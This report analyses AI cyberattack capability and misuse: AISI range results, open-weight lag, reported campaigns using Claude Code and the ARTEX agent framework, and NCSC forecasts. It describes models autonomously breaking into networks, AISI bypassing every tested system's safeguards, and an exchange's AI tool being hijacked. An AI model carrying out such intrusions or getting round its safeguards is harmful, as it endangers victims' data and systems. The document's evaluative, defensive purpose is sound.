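AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model could combine its separate skills. It simulates a small corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers built in vulnerabilities that lead to the goal.

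In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described agents as losing track of their progress in long operations. Two months later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

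Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test didn't show whether it could attack industrial machinery.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A company or regulator that tests a model once and assumes the result holds for later versions with the same name could miss a change of this size.

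AISI concluded from the first result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Those are large gaps, though organisations that never fully update their software may not be much better protected.

### The Zero Energy range

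AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, with protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and attack-detection software on each machine. The main change from AISI's earlier ranges was that the designers didn't plant a way in. The models' goal was to take control of the Windows systems in the research area, and they had to find their own route.

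AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models named in the title succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
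| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building one. A more useful comparison would be the time a skilled human team would take to solve Zero Energy.

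GPT-6.2 Astra's median figures work out to roughly $11 an hour. Rodriguez and colleagues priced a human security expert at about $250 an hour, so the expert would have to finish in about 40 minutes to match the model's median total cost. Nobody is likely to take over such a network that quickly. The model is therefore probably much cheaper than an expert on this task, even though there is no human time to compare.

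The models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its earlier ranges. A model that only repeats known techniques is mainly a danger to people who haven't dealt with known flaws, but one that can also do research gives careful owners more reason to worry. The NCSC responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

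### What ten or twelve runs can show

A handful of runs can't establish a model's success rate precisely. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65% for its true success rate. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten runs, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

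GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is more informative. A model with a 78% chance of success would win 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher than that. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% bound, because it sets only a lower limit. The same calculations for AISI's main range results give:

| Range and model | Successes | True rates that fit the result |
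|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview in April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower, newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Above 76% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Above 78% |

The apparent doubling of Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Two models that each had a 50% chance of success on each attempt would differ by three or more successes in about 26% of such comparisons. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

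Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, chance alone would assign all three failures to Sol and all 12 successes to Astra only once in 455 times. The results don't show which of the two Astra models is more reliable, and the two differ clearly only in speed and cost.

All of these ranges describe repeated runs on one network. Twelve runs on Zero Energy provide a lot of information about GPT-6.2 Astra's chances on that network, but they are closer to a single observation of how it would do against other companies. One run on each of twelve different networks would have been more useful for estimating that, but far more expensive.

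The success rate an attacker needs also depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker who goes unnoticed can keep trying, and at 30% per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts a defender who closes the way in, the attacker may not get a second attempt, which would leave the overall chance of success at 30%.

### From a test network to a real one

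AISI tested the models on Zero Energy without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, warns that the results don't reflect performance with those safeguards on. Turning them off is the right way to measure capability, because otherwise a refusal would look like an inability. The results show which capabilities the safeguards have to keep from people with ordinary accounts.

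A mistake in the setup also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were in effect starting as an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore poor evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately in the next version of the range.

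That mistake matters less for a ransomware gang that gets its initial access from another group, because the gang needs help with the later steps, which Zero Energy did test. It matters more for a novice who has no such contacts and still has to gain access.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to watch the network and no person or AI that could respond to an intrusion. The results therefore don't show whether a model could stay hidden from people looking for it.

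A security team's usefulness would have depended partly on how soon it noticed the attack. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours. An attack at that speed could be over long before a typical victim noticed. But a model that runs many experiments in a short time may be much noisier than the human intruders in Mandiant's cases, and nothing in the range discouraged it from making noise.

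Zorz also notes that AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation, and that the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Another difference Zorz lists is that the models' goal was narrower than a criminal's, since they only had to gain control and didn't have to steal anything, disrupt the business or collect a ransom.

The effect of the network's size is harder to judge. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment, so the models had less to search but also fewer weaknesses to find. An ordinary company with hundreds of employees and a neglected server might be easier to attack than AISI's test network.

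AISI says the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true for this kind of environment, where a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a skilled person giving directions could all improve on them. But the models might do worse against a live company, because several of the test's conditions favoured the attacker. The security firm Irregular, for instance, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets.

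There is strong evidence that a model can now plan and complete a long attack on a reasonably well-protected network when nobody interferes. The evidence that it can do so while people are actively defending the network is much weaker. AISI said in spring 2026 that it was adding active defences to its ranges, and results from those would strengthen the evidence more than another perfect score on an unwatched network.

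### How long safeguards can hold a capability back

The models that solved The Last Ones and Zero Energy are closed, so their developers can still refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the models. How long these measures can keep an ability from attackers depends partly on how soon an open-weight model has the same ability.

AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in mid-2026. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these comparisons, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

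The separate tasks are better evidence because there are many more of them. The range results are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier. AISI couldn't tell whether the open-weight models lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

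Open-weight models were considerably cheaper to run:

| Model | Cost of a full range run | Average cost of a separate task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The range figures are for 100 million tokens at the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker's real costs could differ. For the separate tasks, AISI compared Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and it compared Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro. It counted only tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

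An attacker could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. Extra runs help if the model fails by chance, but they achieve little if it gets stuck at the same step every time. The savings are therefore most useful for simple attacks on many targets, which V4-Pro can already carry out reliably, and least useful for a long attack on one difficult network.

Suppose a closed model becomes the first to carry out a new kind of attack on 1 January, and its safeguards work perfectly. If the lag holds, criminals will be able to download a model with about the same ability between May and August. Making the closed model's safeguards stricter in September won't keep the ability from anyone willing to run the open model.

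The safeguards may fail even sooner. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some systems took expert testers much more effort than others.

A delay of a few months still helps defenders. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about an ability that attackers can't yet use easily. An organisation that takes 32 days to install a fix, the median in Verizon's earlier data, could install several rounds of fixes in four months, but the delay doesn't help protect an old server that nobody maintains.

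The lag could also change. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models released up to February 2026, before the jumps in ability seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It doesn't claim that open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. If they do, open-weight models that match a closed model released in September 2026 will be available to download between January and April 2027.

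## Misuse observed in the world

Tests of a model's abilities don't show whether criminals and spies use it, or for what. Public evidence about this comes mainly from AI developers, who can read what people ask their models, and from the security firms and agencies that investigate break-ins. The earliest reports describe hackers using models much as office workers do.

### State-linked users in 2024

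In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had found five state-linked hacking groups among OpenAI's users and that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Two of the groups had links to China, and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups used OpenAI's models to translate technical papers, look up public information, fix errors in code and draft text that was probably meant for phishing. The Russian group researched satellite communications and radar imaging.

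People still did the hacking themselves. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had not identified any significant attack that used the models they were monitoring closely. OpenAI thought GPT-4 added only a little to what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools, roughly what its red team had found a year earlier.

The companies could see the groups' questions but not what the groups did with the answers. A translated paper on radar, for example, might have helped an operation that nobody has connected with it. So the reports are good evidence of how these groups used the models, but much weaker evidence that no harm followed.

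### Google's threat reports

Google found a similar pattern among state-linked users of its Gemini models. Its *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) reported that groups linked to Iran used Gemini the most, and that Gemini helped attackers work faster and in greater volume without giving them new abilities. Attackers again commonly used the models to research targets, fix code, and write or translate text.

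In November 2025, Google described malicious programs that send requests to a language model while they run on a victim's computer. One was an experiment that asked Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that security software would not recognise it. Google judged that this program couldn't yet break into a network. Another, which Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine, asked a model for the commands it needed to collect documents. The accountancy body ICAEW summarised Google's findings as showing that such tools were not very successful and were still being tested, which fits the first program better than the second.

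According to HSToday, Britain's NCSC found in its 2025 annual review that hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models to improve existing tactics rather than to create new kinds of attack.

### An extortion campaign

In August 2025, Anthropic published the first well-documented case of a model doing much of a criminal's technical work. Its threat intelligence report described one criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

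A criminal used Claude to help find targets, collect passwords and get into networks. Claude also helped decide which data to take, suggested ransom amounts based on the victims' finances, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal chose the scheme, directed Claude, and threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not publish what the victims paid, so the financial loss is unknown.

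Anthropic said that this work would once have taken a team. That is plausible, since reading stolen accounts and writing a separate demand for each of 17 victims is slow. But the case doesn't show how many of the 17 the criminal could have robbed alone, and someone able to direct an agent through a network may already have known a good deal about hacking.

The same report contains a clearer case of help to a novice. A seller in Britain offered ransomware for between $400 and $1,200, and Anthropic thought the seller couldn't have built it without Claude. The uplift was large for the seller but probably much smaller for the buyers, because criminals had been able to buy or rent ransomware for years.

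### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic called this the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. By its estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attack.

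The group's operators chose the targets and built the software that connected Claude to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude then examined the targets' systems, exploited flaws, collected login details and moved through the networks. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic later reported that Claude had also gathered tens of thousands of internal records and prepared them for copying. A person directed the final transfer to the attackers' machine. The victims included government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, though Anthropic did not quantify the harm.

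Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let defenders check the account or look for the same intruders. Anthropic also corrected an early statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

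Claude also invented login details and presented public information as secret, as ICAEW notes. These mistakes slowed the attackers, because someone had to check the results.

Guru and colleagues answered some of the criticism in a June 2026 review. They concede that the list of techniques was unremarkable, since the group used 30 and some low-risk users in their data used more. In their view, the campaign stood out because one agent linked the techniques into a continuous operation and chose its next steps itself. They say Anthropic shares technical traces with partners in government and industry, which may help defenders but doesn't allow the public to check the account.

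"80 to 90%" also sounds more precise than it is. An ordinary scanning program can send 10,000 requests after a person types one command, but that doesn't mean it did 99.99% of the work of an attack. The useful figure would be how many hours of skilled work Claude saved, which Anthropic did not estimate. Still, Tentler's doubt now looks less justified. A year later, other companies were reporting attacks that other groups had run in much the same way with cheaper models.

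### A year of banned accounts

Most of the review by Guru and colleagues covers the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to write malware, and 80% had used Claude Code. Over the year, the users moved somewhat from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Phishing and developing attack tools became less common, while searching a victim's network for user accounts became more common.

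Anthropic gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and through which product, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of that rise, but the selection of accounts may matter too. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) notes that the 832 accounts were only some of those the company banned, and Guru and colleagues picked the ones with enough detail to classify. Someone who asked for a single phishing email probably left too little to analyse. Phishing would also become rarer in Anthropic's data, without becoming rarer overall,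 if criminals started using a cheaper model for it.

In the review, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya goes further in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), describing the findings as consistent with AI letting unskilled attackers work at the level of far more capable ones.

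The data can't establish that, because a risk score includes harm that might have happened, and the review has no record of what the same people could do without Claude. Claude also graded their skill, based on their prompts and use of tools. A weak correlation still suggests that defenders shouldn't dismiss an attacker who seems unskilled.

Mishcon de Reya cautions that the most capable attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using open-source models or other providers, and by October 2026 some of them were doing so.

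### The ARTEX campaigns

ARTEX is a free, open-source framework that its developers built for authorised security testing and released in July 2026. It turns a language model into an agent by connecting it to ordinary security tools. Users can choose which model to connect, so no single AI developer sees everything they do with ARTEX.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reported in October that a state-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX to speed up an attack involving ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. Compromising a supplier can give an intruder access to many customers at once. In this attack, it let the group misuse the credentials of applications in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office service.

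A week later, the security company CrowdStrike described a second campaign, by a group with links to China, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The report is unusually informative because CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents at work after the attackers occasionally left their own server exposed. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders got into nine of them and continued working inside.

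The agents ran mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. Reading that many tokens would cost about $17 at the price AISI reported for its tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro. CrowdStrike did not say which DeepSeek model the group used, so the actual cost may have been different, but it was probably small compared with a hacker's wages.

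People chose the targets, gave instructions in Chinese at important points, and supplied stolen material. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022. The file contained keys that the owner had probably never changed. The agent used them to read people's mail, where it found settings for the internal network, and combined these settings with another key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. The agent may have saved the group days of work, but the theft depended on two earlier leaks and on old keys that the owner hadn't replaced.

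Zorz also covers a smaller campaign that the security company Kaspersky found, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers, who were apparently Chinese speakers, used a different framework. Kaspersky could separate the work of people from the work of the agent:

| Step | Who did it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | People | Not reported |
| Studying the network | People | About a day |
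| No activity | – | Two weeks |
| Securing a foothold and examining the first machine | Agent | Two minutes |
| Mapping the wider network | Agent | About five hours |
| Gap before the next step | – | A few days |
| Moving to other machines, collecting passwords and copying a database | Agent | Less than an hour |

The agent's steps took about six hours in an operation that lasted more than two weeks. Doubling the agent's speed would have saved about three hours, which is little compared with the two-week pause. Kaspersky estimated that three to four days passed between installing the agent and taking over the administrator accounts, mostly in the gap after the mapping. A security team that took a day to investigate the first alarm could still have saved the database if the agent's first steps had triggered it, but not if the last step had.

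Criminals soon used ARTEX as well. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a group that began using it in October to attack financial organisations for money. By late November, Microsoft had counted six groups using ARTEX, including the first two. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says the groups used it to "accelerate their existing workflows" in studying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting websites.

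Removing the framework from GitHub, where its developers had published it, did not stop it from spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. The number of attackers could be lower or higher, because some panels may belong to legitimate testers, one person may appear at several addresses, and careful users don't leave a panel exposed. The findings still show that a takedown achieves little once people have copies, a problem that also applies to open-weight models.

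### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission confirmed in November 2026 that it had detected what its spokesperson called an "AI-generated cyber campaign" on 22 October. The Commission did not name the tool (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*), but POLITICO reported that the EU's own cybersecurity service had identified ARTEX.

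The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. It said at first that it had no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. Four days later, it warned users of its EU Academy training website about a data leak, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).

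The public facts don't show how much AI contributed to this breach. Nobody has published how the attackers got in or what they did by hand. The Commission had also disclosed breaches in January and March, before ARTEX was available, so other intruders had got in without it. But the FBI has warned that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. If this was one of them, the staff on duty had very little time to react. That figure describes only the fastest cases, and the typical time could be much longer.

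### More attacks without new techniques

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses across organisations' internet-facing systems. Some of the attacks caused downtime. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that others gave intruders a foothold that a person or an agent could use later.

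The agency also said that none of the weaknesses were new. Attackers were using passwords that programmers had accidentally left in published code, default passwords, and services that required no password. The agents ran common security tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability. Yet Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the same post as attributing "an uplift in capability" to the frameworks.

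These statements are compatible because the tools haven't changed, but AI agents can now operate them quickly, persistently and for very little money. Suppose one organisation in 100 has left a working password where anyone can read it. A person who checks ten organisations a day will find one such password about every ten days. An agent that uses the same tool to check 1,000 organisations a day will find about ten passwords daily.

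An agent's thoroughness can also raise its chance of success against each target. A person will usually move on after trying the 50 most likely places in a company's systems, but an agent can try all 5,000 and find in minutes a key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC says that agents do try every password and entry point they find.

Cheaper attacks make it profitable to target victims who weren't worth the effort before. If an attempt has a 1% chance of earning $2,000, it is worth $20 on average. A criminal whose time is worth $50 an hour won't spend an hour on it, but will spend $1 to have an AI agent try. Small organisations are losing the partial protection they had when attacking them was unprofitable.

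The phrase "no new capability" also applies only to a typical attacker. A beginner who can't interpret a scanner's output may still gain a lot from an agent that can. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told Martin that such tools let attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities "with less skill than ever before". He may be right, but the groups that Microsoft and CrowdStrike named were mostly established ones. The published cases from autumn 2026 are better evidence of increased activity by skilled attackers than of novices becoming dangerous.

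The new attacks are noisy. The agents send a lot of traffic and interact with almost anything they find, so defenders can spot them by looking for rapid retries and unusual numbers of requests. In *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, described the activity that month as "low sophistication but high volume and high pace". The agency warns that future frameworks may be quieter. It also says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Many organisations don't follow that practice.

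Neither Martin nor Faisal gives a number for the "marked rise", so outsiders can't tell whether attacks went up by half or tenfold. The agents' noise also makes the trend harder to judge. Suppose 500 attackers use agents and 500 work by hand, and defenders notice 80% of those using agents but only 40% of those working by hand. They will record 400 attacks with AI and 200 without, and conclude that AI is behind two-thirds of attacks when the true share is half. If the agents become quieter, recorded attacks could fall while real ones increase.

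### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The AI tool used in the $6.3 billion Binance hack belonged to Binance, not the attackers, so listing the hack as an AI attack could mislead. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the thieves could have done everything else without AI.

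If Segal is right, the attackers got in mainly by deceiving people, and the theft is poor evidence of uplift. The attackers may also have used AI in ways that left no trace, perhaps to prepare for the interviews. An investigator who finds a well-written message can't usually tell whether a model wrote it.

Even a complete account of the tools wouldn't show how much of the loss to attribute to AI. The hijacked tool was necessary for all $6.3 billion if the thieves had no other way to the money, but if they would have found another way a month later, it made the theft happen sooner and added little to the total. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so they had other methods, though those methods might not have worked at Binance.

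The theft equals about 30% of all the losses that Americans reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, so a total for "losses caused by AI" in 2026 could be enormous or quite modest depending on how its compiler classifies this one incident.

### What investigators cannot see

A developer can see what users ask its models for but often not what happens to the victims, while an investigator can see the victim's network but usually not the attacker's conversation with the model. When attackers switch from closed models to open ones that they run themselves, the developer no longer has a record of their requests. Faisal reports that the attackers in the NCSC's cases were using cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Fewer bans at Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore mean that misuse has fallen, or only that it has moved elsewhere.

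CrowdStrike obtained both halves because Vapor Panda left a server exposed. More careful groups don't make that mistake, so the most detailed public accounts describe attackers who were careless at least once. Those attackers may also be worse than others at using AI. The published cases are probably better evidence of ordinary misuse than of the best that a well-run intelligence service can do.

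The companies that publish these reports choose which cases to describe. An agent taking over a ministry's network makes a striking report, while a failed attack that used $40 of computing may go unnoticed. Security companies also sell protection against the threats they describe, and an AI developer that exposes a clever attack advertises its vigilance and its model's power. These incentives don't make the reports false, but Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that neither CrowdStrike's account nor the early press coverage cites confirmation from a government or a victim. The evidence that attackers use agents is stronger than the evidence for any single case, because Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky, the FBI and the NCSC all described such use in the same few months.

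Nobody can observe how many of the 200 organisations Vapor Panda would have attacked in those 11 days without ARTEX. The nearest substitute is the group's earlier record. CrowdStrike had not seen Vapor Panda use AI before, and Zorz reports that the group's list of targets grew when it started. Such before-and-after evidence would help most, especially if investigators published the number of targets, successful break-ins and days of work for each period. Even then, new orders or more staff might explain part of the growth, as might the exposed server, which let CrowdStrike see attempts it would otherwise have missed.

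## Assessments by intelligence and security agencies

Intelligence agencies can see some of what AI developers and private investigators miss, because they also collect secret information about attackers. The UK's NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published assessments of how AI affects cyberattacks in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Each looked about two years ahead.

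### How an assessment differs from an experiment

NCSC analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and public sources, then judge what is likely to happen. RAND's trial could show how far novices got on a set of challenges, but not whether a ransomware gang was planning to use AI. The analysts can address that sort of question, but their answer is an expert opinion rather than a measurement made under fixed conditions and published in enough detail for others to repeat it.

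The analysts state likelihood in fixed terms, so that "likely" means the same thing in every assessment. The terms come from the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets standards for this work across the UK government:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
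| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

"Unlikely" is a weaker word in these assessments than in ordinary speech. About three in ten of the events that analysts call unlikely should happen, so when one does, it doesn't show that the analysts were wrong. A "realistic possibility" has slightly less than an even chance.

The yardstick covers the probability of an effect but not its size. In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks, a judgement that would be correct whether the volume rose by 1% or tripled.

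### January 2024: better phishing, little else

The first assessment covered the two years to January 2026. The NCSC divided attackers into three classes and estimated how much AI would help each class with five kinds of work. It used four grades of uplift: minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
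|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Tools (malware and exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration (stealing data) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The table mostly covers deceiving people and sorting through stolen data. The NCSC thought attackers would need good training data for anything more advanced. A model might produce malware that security filters missed, but only if someone had trained it on high-quality exploits. The agency saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had collected enough malware to train such a model. It thought advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and highly likely to stay limited to groups with money, data and expertise in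 both AI and hacking.

The table's row on tools is hard to reconcile with the text. In the table, the NCSC rated the gain as moderate for novices and minimal for organised criminals, but in the text it judged that any limited uplift in malware, exploits and lateral movement was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable. The table may cover simple malware that a professional could already write, and the text harder work, but the NCSC didn't explain the difference.

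The forecast also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society. The NCSC warned that such a breakthrough could change its view of malware and zero-days.

### May 2025: from people to software

Sixteen months later, the NCSC had shifted its focus from phishing to software vulnerabilities. It judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find and exploit them. It also judged that by 2027, AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, increasing attacks on systems without the latest updates.

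The agency judged it highly likely that skilled groups able to adapt a model, or build a national one for the purpose, would get better at finding zero-days. It expected most other groups to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. Novices, starting from a low base, would gain from tools that skilled criminals sold as a service.

The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would still need to be involved. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences failed to keep up. It qualified its forecasts with a warning that "technical surprise is likely."

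### November 2026: named states and infrastructure

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026, extends the forecasts to 2028. The agency's annual review, from the same month, gives its judgements about attacks on the UK by then. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. The agency also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

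*UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Burrows, 2026) reports the agency's view that attackers are more likely to use AI to scale up existing techniques than to find entirely new vulnerabilities. A week earlier, governments and companies had been rushing to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in a programming language used by 70% of websites. The agency's view is compatible with that discovery, because most attackers don't need a new flaw while so many old ones remain unfixed. In the review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

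In January 2024 the agency judged it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. "Almost certain" is the strongest term on the yardstick, so the agency's estimates of likelihood could hardly rise between then and 2026. Its growing concern shows in the events it chose to forecast, which went from better phishing emails to ransomware in a power company.

In June 2026, Richard Horne, the agency's head, said attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across UK infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The agency's November forecast about infrastructure used the term "highly likely", but a single ransomware attack would fulfil it, while exploitation "at scale" would take many attacks. The higher probability therefore doesn't show that the agency had become more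 worried in those five months.
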